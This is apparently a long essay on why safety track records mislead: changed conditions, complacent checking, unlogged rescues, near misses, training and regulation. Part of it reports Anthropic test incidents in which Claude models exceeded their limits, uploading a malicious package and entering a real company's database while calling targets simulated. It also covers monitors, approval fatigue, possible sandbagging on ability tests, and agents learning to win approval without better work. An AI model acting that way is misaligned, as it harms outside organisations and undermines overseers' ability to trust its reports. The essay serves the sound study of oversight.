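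Protected and unprotected software would have flown identically on Ariane 4. Each launch was equally likely to succeed with either, so a hundred more launches would not have helped anyone tell them apart. One simulated flight along the Ariane 5 trajectory could have revealed the difference.

Reusing the software on a faster rocket was itself a change, even though nobody had touched the code. Changing code often introduces faults, so there was some sense in leaving it alone, but that argument applies to software that stays in the conditions where it has worked before.

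### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Discarding a system's track record after every change would be too strict. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, comes close to this by accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) examine how much of the record still counts as evidence when there is reason to think a change was for the better.

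When a system or its surroundings change, the assessor states how confident she is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Her reasons might be that engineers have fixed known defects or added an independent safety monitor, or that the old situation was a test deliberately harsher than real use. Her remaining doubt should reflect how often such changes have made things worse in the past. The case for reusing Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 would have failed at this step, because Ariane 5's trajectory was harder on the software.

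The paper then applies conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, a company has driven its self-driving cars in one city without a death and wants to move to a second. It is 90% confident in each city that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for them than the first. The company needs to know how far the cars must drive in the second city without a death before it can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe there as human drivers, who have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

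With these beliefs, and enough past driving, the worst case divides up like this:

- There is an 85% chance that the cars are excellent in both cities.
- There is a 5% chance that they are slightly too dangerous in both.
- There is a 5% chance that they are almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second.
- There is a 5% chance that they are hopeless in the first city and excellent in the second.

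The table shows what the formula of Salako and colleagues gives for first-city records of different lengths.

| Miles without a death in the first city | Miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

If the company ignored the first city, it would need 75.5 million miles of new driving. A single mile in the first city slightly increases that requirement, because it rules out the last possibility on the list, which was favourable for the second city. As the miles in the first city add up, they rule out cars that are too dangerous in both cities, and the company needs less new driving. The record is most useful at around 460 million miles.

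After that, a longer perfect record begins to lose value as evidence of safety. Even an excellent car, with one fatal crash per 10 billion miles, has only a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without one. A car that is almost perfect in the first city would nearly always do so. A longer perfect record therefore makes the third possibility more likely, in which the car is almost perfect in the first city but dangerous in the second.

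Salako and colleagues point out that the company's stated beliefs do not rule out the possibility that excellence in one city is a sign of danger in another. They expect readers to object that nobody believes this, and they agree. An assessor who can justify a further belief, such as a limit on how much worse the second city could be, should add it and recalculate. Without one, she has no proof that more success in the first city will help her in the second.

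The assessor's confidence in the improvement also has to be high to be useful. If the company were only 80% confident that the second city was no worse, which is less than its 90% confidence in the cars themselves, a small increase in that 80% would not reduce the required miles. These figures all concern the chance of failure, and do not account for a machine that fails in one setting because it was pursuing a goal other than the intended one all along.

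### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each happened during a security test in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

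In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems, all probably security companies' scanners, ran the package. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. On that account, the models attacked real targets only because they thought the targets were fake. But a model would also produce the same transcripts if it was so set on finishing its task that it explained away every sign that the targets were real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

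To separate the two explanations, its researchers reran the model from particular moments in the transcript with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore mattered less than the July account had suggested.

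The researchers used the same method on a second model, which was internal to Anthropic and unreleased. It had broken into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. An operator reading only that transcript would probably credit the model with good judgment. But when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic says that its restraint may have been luck.

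Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of test, and found no other incidents as serious as these four, which took up seven test runs, or about one in 69 million. But in a simulated test that copied the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures can be right because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts put a model in that position. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits, and its checks before release did not reveal the problem.

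Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of simulated runs. This is an improvement, but it is hard to interpret because in every such run the model first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. We cannot tell from these runs whether the models attack only when they correctly recognise a simulation or would always find a reason to call their target simulated.

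Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a fifth case, in which the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. The model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

There are reasons not to draw broad conclusions from these cases. In the tests, the models were instructed to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

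### Harmless for lack of ability

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. The argument relies partly on a track record, claiming that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe and widespread hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The report also draws on tests and on the details of training, and lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

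In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but made no cuts.

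This is a good reason to be reassured about those models, because a system that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its goals. But the absence of a catastrophe is therefore very little evidence about what those goals are.

Suppose a company is 90% confident that the software keeping its drone inside the company's land works properly, and the drone's battery is too small to take it past the boundary anyway. The drone stays inside for 50 flights. It would have done so whether or not the software worked, so the flights provide no evidence about the software, and the company should still be 90% confident. But the company may see those flights as a reason to fit a battery large enough to take the drone past the boundary. If it does, and bad software would let the drone stray on one flight in five, there is a 2% chance that the drone will stray on the next flight and a 10% chance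 that it will stray at least once in the next 50.

In Salako and colleagues' terms, a more capable model is a new version B, and its developer would need good reason to think it no worse than the old one. Better training may provide part of that reason. For one kind of behaviour, the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated test does so. But any remaining fault could do more damage in a more capable model, so the developer can't assume that the total risk has fallen.

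If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, that reason can also stop holding without anyone noticing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

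Tests of ability also have the equal-odds problem. A model that can't do a dangerous task and one that can but holds back will both fail the test, so a failure doesn't show which kind of model was tested. Anthropic's report lists as another limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

### What good behaviour in ordinary use still contributes

A long record of good behaviour is evidence that the same version of a system will keep behaving well in the same kind of use. It rules out a system that fails often or has a bad motive that would have shown in everyday work. For many purposes, that is all an operator needs. If a software agent has sorted invoices correctly for two years, its owner can expect it to continue, even without knowing why it sorts them correctly.

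Ordinary use can help distinguish between explanations for a machine's success if conditions vary enough. Suppose each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a new cable, and a drone that follows stored routes always hits it. That drone has a 95% chance of completing 50 flights, so 50 successes barely change the odds that a drone detects cables rather than following stored routes. But a drone that follows stored routes has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 flights, so 5,000 successes would multiply those odds by about 150. The longer record helps only because about five of the flights would have met a new cable.

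The number of flights is therefore a poor measure of how much the company has learned about the drone's methods. A better measure is the number of times the two kinds of drone would have acted differently, such as on flights past unmapped cables.

These occasions are harder to recognise with a language model. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader may behave differently when it predicts that nobody will check its work, so the two kinds of model are most likely to differ on unchecked work. Operators are also least likely to see the results of that work. Someone could examine a sample of it later, but a model that predicts this has the same incentive to behave well as it had under the grader.

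A safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use, can still include such a record as evidence that the system does its usual job well and that certain faults must be rare. The power company could use the drone's log this way to justify another season over the same fields. For the busy road, the company would learn more by hanging a dummy cable across the route and flying the drone towards it.

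## How growing trust weakens the checks behind the record

A drone crash gets into the power company's log whether or not anyone was watching the flight. Many other failures are recorded only if someone looks for them. A misfiled invoice or a faulty line of code looks like finished work until somebody checks it. When failures are this easy to miss, operators' trust can change the record it is based on. As successes build trust, operators check less and notice fewer failures, so the record improves even though the machine hasn't changed.

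Suppose an accounts office uses a software agent to sort invoices, and the agent files 10% of them wrongly. A clerk checks a random 90% of its work and spots every error in what she checks. In a busy month she checks only 60%, so recorded errors fall by a third. She concludes that the agent has improved and cuts her checking by another third, to 40%.

| Share checked | Errors found per 1,000 invoices | Errors missed | Recorded error rate |
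|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 6% |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 4% |

The agent made 100 errors per 1,000 invoices throughout. Its recorded error rate fell by more than half while the number of errors that got past the clerk rose sixfold. In the Beta trust model, with weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, the change would raise the level at which her trust settles from 0.77 to 0.89. The calculation behind the table is:

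recorded error rate = true error rate × share checked × chance that a check catches an error

The office could correct for the second factor by recording how many invoices she checked. She found 90 errors in 900 invoices at first and 40 in 400 later, which is 10% both times. The third factor is harder to detect. If she still opened 900 invoices but skimmed them and caught only 40 of the 90 errors, the office would calculate an error rate of 4.4% and have no sign that anything was wrong.

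Some missed errors come to light without a check. If suppliers complain about one in 20 of them, complaints rise from one to six per 2,000 invoices. But the office would notice the rise only if it tracked complaints separately, because the total number of recorded errors would still have fallen by about half.

Checking less is the right response to a machine that has really improved, and some official advice recommends it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. This is sound as long as the checks that produced the data stayed equally strict. The accounts office would be relaxing its checks on the basis of a record that looked better because its earlier, looser checks had caught fewer errors.

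### Complacency and automation bias

In the best-known experiment on this, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

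The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the groups differed widely in how many failures they caught. Participants caught about 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. If both routines had failed equally often, a record of only the caught failures would have shown about two and a half times as many for the varying routine.

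When watching the systems was participants' only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. They were therefore able to spot the failures, but when they had other work to do, they seem to have moved their attention away from the automated task. The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that people watch a more reliable machine less closely, although other research on monitoring suggests that they do.

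In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected complacency with automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A pilot may fail to act because the aid gave no warning, or act on a wrong warning although her instruments contradict it. Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency and automation bias largely to attention, found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone do not reliably remove them.

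Their explanation also includes a feedback loop. An operator who skips a check usually suffers no harm, because the machine was usually right. She comes to believe that skipping checks is safe, and skips more of them until a failure hurts her. This resembles normalization of deviance, because people come to accept a lower standard of checking.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who misses a failure is not necessarily complacent. They reasoned that someone with several things to watch has to divide her time, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. On their view, she is complacent only if she looks less often than that schedule requires.

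Applying this standard to the clerk shows how a distorted record can mislead even a careful person. Suppose that checking a piece of the agent's work takes $1 of her time and a missed error costs the office $20. Each check prevents an average loss of $2, so she should check everything she can. But her earlier cuts in checking have produced a recorded error rate of 4%. If she believes that rate, a check seems to prevent a loss of only 80 cents, and she will sensibly stop.

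### People checking AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international panel of experts, finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used an AI system's suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes, which fits the second step of the loop, in which trust leads to less checking. But participants presumably already held those attitudes before the experiment, so this result is a correlation.

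Checks can also weaken because people lose the skill to make them. The report cites a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began using it. A clinician who has lost some skill will find fewer of the AI's mistakes even if she looks just as hard. The report calls for further studies before anyone relies heavily on this kind of finding. It also says the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

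Programmers who review code from AI agents show a similar pattern. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, reports that research has linked repeated exposure to agents' proposed changes with more approvals and fewer comments on individual lines. Approvals would rise and comments would fall whether reviewers had become careless or the code had improved.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that weaker checking could also change the agent itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour plans that read smoothly. The agent could then get better at winning approval, and its approval rate could rise, without its work improving. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has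 happened to any particular system.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the operator and the software did.

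The operator had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without incident, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At about 45 miles per hour, the car would have covered a third of a mile in that time.

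On the second lap, the operator looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing how it classified her and could not account for someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed the car to delay emergency braking for a second, partly to give the operator time to take control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

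The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Watching television at the wheel could also have been simple misconduct, unrelated to trust. The evidence can't fully settle this, because nobody knows how well she paid attention on her first few trips. A decline in her attention over 73 trips would be strong evidence that growing trust had made her less watchful, but investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed a video of her driving.

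Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In less than a year, these reviews had still identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones, so the company had reason to suspect that there were more. Uber had never disciplined this operator, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company trusted her because of a clean record that almost nobody had checked. Her own trust in the car had a similar weakness, since it was based on trips she had only partly watched.

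About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. The second operator had taken notes on the car's behaviour, and a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB points out that a second person could also have noticed danger or reminded the driver to watch the road. The driver in the crash was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving, to avoid possible radar interference, so the driver was the remaining protection.

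When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

### Auto-approval in Claude Code

The largest body of data on how supervision changes with experience comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they did.

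| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from the moment it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The first row shows that experienced users gave up the check before each action twice as often as beginners, which looks like the beginning of complacency. The second row seems to point the other way. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

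This reading is plausible, and the figures count against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising. But a rise in interruptions doesn't show that people became more watchful. Suppose that users, however experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't. If turns are spread evenly over sessions, raising the share of sessions with auto-approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% without anyone getting better at supervising.

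Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The experienced users are an unusual group, too. The auto-approval chart covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published its study the following February averaged about five sessions a day. Some of the rise in auto-approval may be survivorship bias, since people who had a bad experience with the agent had probably left. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and that the default settings encouraged beginners to approve each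 step. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

#### Telling complacency from selective supervision

Checking fewer cases does less harm if the operator can pick out the ones most likely to contain errors. Suppose the clerk who checks 40% of invoices can now recognise the difficult ones, and those 400 invoices contain 80 of the 100 errors. She would miss only 20. When she checked 900 at random, she caught about 90 errors, so she would now catch nearly as many with less than half the work. If she still picked her 400 at random, she would miss about 60.

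An auditor could tell these two clerks apart by checking a random sample of the invoices each clerk left unchecked. About 3% of the selective clerk's would be wrong, compared with 10% of the other's. The equivalent for Claude Code would be an independent review of actions that users let through without looking, with separate results for beginners and experienced users. Interruption rates can't replace this review because they don't measure the errors users missed.

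Mitchell and colleagues suggest further measures. A company could plant known errors in an agent's output and see how many each user catches. It could also check whether users spend longer on complicated plans than on simple ones, as a selective supervisor should. If review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, users may be paying less attention. Each measure has drawbacks, because recording how closely employees look at their screens is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to score well without supervising any better.

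Asking users how carefully they check would be easier than observing them, but less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how programmers meant to review code and how they actually did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether people who give agents more freedom pay closer attention to the actions they do approve.

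### Approval fatigue and automatic permission mode

Anthropic has also published evidence that approving each action was a weak check to begin with. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post from August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

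A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests, because if only 3% deserve a refusal, a perfect supervisor will approve 97%. To find out whether people were still reading, Anthropic ran the kind of test that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It paid 1,053 people to work with the agent and replaced one routine request in each session with a dangerous command. According to a summary by Hyrax, a software company, 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. Participants caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

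A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands approves about six for every one she refuses. A record of her refusals would greatly understate how often the agent proposes dangerous commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the loop, since each harmless request gives people another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Tiredness could also explain it. But even at the start, before much trust or fatigue could have built up in the session, people missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so most of the problem must have another cause. Some users probably didn't understand the commands, and others may have already had the habit of clicking "approve". The testers were also working for pay, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own files.

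Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most individual and team plans that August, hands these approvals to other AI models. One scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions from attackers. Another judges riskier actions before they run, starting with a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

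In the test with planted commands, auto mode caught 89% of them, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. This consistency makes it easier to judge an agent by its record, because a change in the number of blocked actions is less likely to come from a change in the checking. However, Anthropic designed both the test and the product, and its earlier results were less favorable. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate of misses could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

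Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those actions were also harder for auto mode to recognise, its real miss rate would be higher than 17%, and weak human checking would have made the automatic check look better too.

Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who examines each action. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

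### Rescues that nobody logs

Careful supervision can distort a record as well, if the log counts missions that a person rescued as plain successes.

Suppose that on one trip in 500, a self-driving test car meets a situation it can't handle and will crash unless its operator takes over. The company logs crashes but not takeovers.

| Share of these situations that the operator saves | Average number of trips per crash |
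|---|---|
| 99% | 50,000 |
| 90% | 5,000 |
| None | 500 |

With a very alert operator who prevents 99% of the crashes the car would otherwise have, the log contains one crash in 50,000 trips. If the company takes that as the car's own record and removes the operator, it should expect 100 crashes in the next 50,000 trips. If she stays but grows less attentive and prevents only 90%, crashes become ten times as common, even though the car hasn't changed.

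An operator who makes 73 trips in this car has an 86% chance of never meeting a situation that it can't handle. She is therefore unlikely to learn from her own experience that the car sometimes needs her.

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB report doesn't include how often the operators had to brake for them and how often the car avoided them without help. Uber asked its staff to note unusual events, but after it removed the second operator, the remaining one had to take her eyes off the road to record them. An operator who followed the instruction to keep watching the road would have had less chance to record how often she had to intervene.

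Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own employees intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, but that figure alone would not show that people were still helping several times in a typical session. The fall in interventions could mean that the agent needed less help or that employees were watching less closely. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but only moderately, because Claude decided which tasks had succeeded and may have missed some of the same errors as the employees.

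Counting every intervention as a failure would overstate how often the system fails. Some users interrupt an agent that is doing fine because they want to finish the job themselves, and a nervous driver may brake for a pedestrian the car was about to avoid. If someone recorded the takeover, the company can sometimes check whether it was needed by replaying the scene in a simulator without the driver's input.

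## What helps operators judge a record correctly

A company can log takeovers and close calls only if its staff recognise them when they happen. Most people see a close call as a success, so better record-keeping starts with staff recognising close calls.

### Recognising near misses

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers studied near-miss reporting at NASA using a database of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed missions. The database covered 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News. NASA staff reported more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when a project seemed more significant. The two factors had separate effects and also interacted.

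More reports could simply mean that more went wrong, since an important mission may carry more complicated equipment. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, and again found that both factors made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. They think a strong concern for safety makes people pay attention to how a good result came about.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, at a time when NASA staff reported few near misses. Foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, and each time luck prevented a disaster. The investigation board wrote that NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule and safety, and that "Safety lost out." Madsen says employees are good at working out what their managers really value, so talking about safety isn't enough.

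Encouraging pilots to report more near misses can make a drone look less safe when it hasn't changed. Suppose a drone has a near miss on 8% of flights and its pilots report a quarter of them. If a safety campaign persuades them to report three quarters, the rate in the log will rise from 2% to 6%. If a manager thinks the drone has got worse, or blames the pilots for the increase, the pilots will soon report fewer near misses again.

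People can recognise a near miss without learning from it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, a near miss has to fit a recognised category for people to learn from it, and they have to know that this category has caused accidents before.

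One of its examples is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach, and approaches like it had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident probably wouldn't have happened on a longer runway. A pilot who lands that way on a long runway has no obvious near miss to report.

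Airlines may have had little to learn from some of the near misses they ignored, so a lack of improvement doesn't prove that they missed a lesson. Even good data can be hard to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at four airports recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but none of the aircraft collided.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
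|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous than Minneapolis or just more skilled at handling aircraft close together. Georgetown University says near collisions were 31% more frequent in Atlanta, but on these figures Atlanta had 3.5 times as many in total and slightly fewer per interaction. Memphis looks unusual, because at Atlanta's rate it would have had only one or two near collisions. Neither the totals nor the rates can show whether Atlanta is more skilled. Someone would have to find out what kept the aircraft apart in each case, such as whether the crews were already braking, to tell whether it was a resilient near miss or a vulnerable one.

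### Training with failures

Operators of a reliable machine may work for years without seeing it fail, but trainers can deliberately show them failures. A research group in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and diagnoses the cause, and participants can check the diagnosis against the system's readings.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw an automated aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the failures checked later diagnoses more carefully. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in that experiment still followed a false diagnosis.

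The benefit also seems to depend on the kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained half of their participants with an aid that missed two of ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly but were warned that it might fail. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then gave one false diagnosis.

| Participant's error | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only heard a warning |
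|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

After a single missed alarm during the test, the second group nearly caught up. But people who had learned to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm still trusted its diagnoses. The study had only 23 usable participants, so the percentages are rough, but the gap at the first missed fault is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Trainers should therefore include failures of every function that operators rely on. The power company's pilots would need to practise with a drone that fails to report a cable and with one that reports a cable in the wrong place.

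Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 students, reported in *Misuse of automation*. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a false diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect of seeing an early failure lasts at least a couple of hours, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a year of uneventful work.

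In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 people who accepted a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a company that counted completed checks would have rated them as careful. Participants who caught the error spent longer on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it moved on at their usual speed, which suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in.

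Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review takes the bleaker view that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are compatible with that view if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a fall from nine errors to two is still a valuable improvement.

Training of this kind can also make operators trust an aid too little. An aid that misses two faults in ten during training may miss only one in a thousand at work, and a trainee who counts the staged failures as part of its record will underrate it. Trainers should explain that they chose the failures, and give the real failure rate if they know it.

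### Looking at how a machine was built

Experience with a machine, whether in staged trials or real use, is mainly evidence of how well it performs. Regulators of dangerous machinery also ask how the makers designed and checked it.

Civil aviation regulators rely mainly on this kind of evidence, under guidance such as the software standard DO-178C. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also wants independent checks. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), describes an argument with two "legs".

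The first leg is "production excellence", which means good practice at every stage from specification to installation, including tests of every function. The second is "independent confidence building", in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. Strong evidence for one leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound.

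ONR also limits how reliable a company may claim a computer-based system is. Without a robust justification, the company should not claim that the system fails on fewer than about three in ten of the occasions when it has to act. With such a justification, the lowest failure rate ONR considers justifiable for a single system is one in 10,000. Supporting that claim with 99% confidence by testing alone takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. This is the rule of three with 99% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01. Dividing 4.6 by 46,000 gives one in 10,000.

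If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the company has to correct them, re-examine its production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. ONR treats a fault as evidence about everything else that the same process produced. The power company did the opposite when its mechanics repaired the drone eight times and sent it out again.

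Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic than aviation's. Airline deaths in the United States have become extremely rare, which is a strong argument for aviation's approach. But that safety record also reflects decades of mandatory incident reporting, through which the industry has found and corrected problems that the original assessments missed. A new aircraft type or drone has no such history. Nuclear regulators also have an easier task, because companies can test for one failure in 10,000.

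Both approaches work less well for machines that learn their behaviour from data. Engineers have mature methods for checking that conventional software meets its specification, but those methods are hard to apply to abilities that come from training, such as a self-driving car's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It helps people judge a track record because whoever writes it has to state which claim the record is supposed to support.

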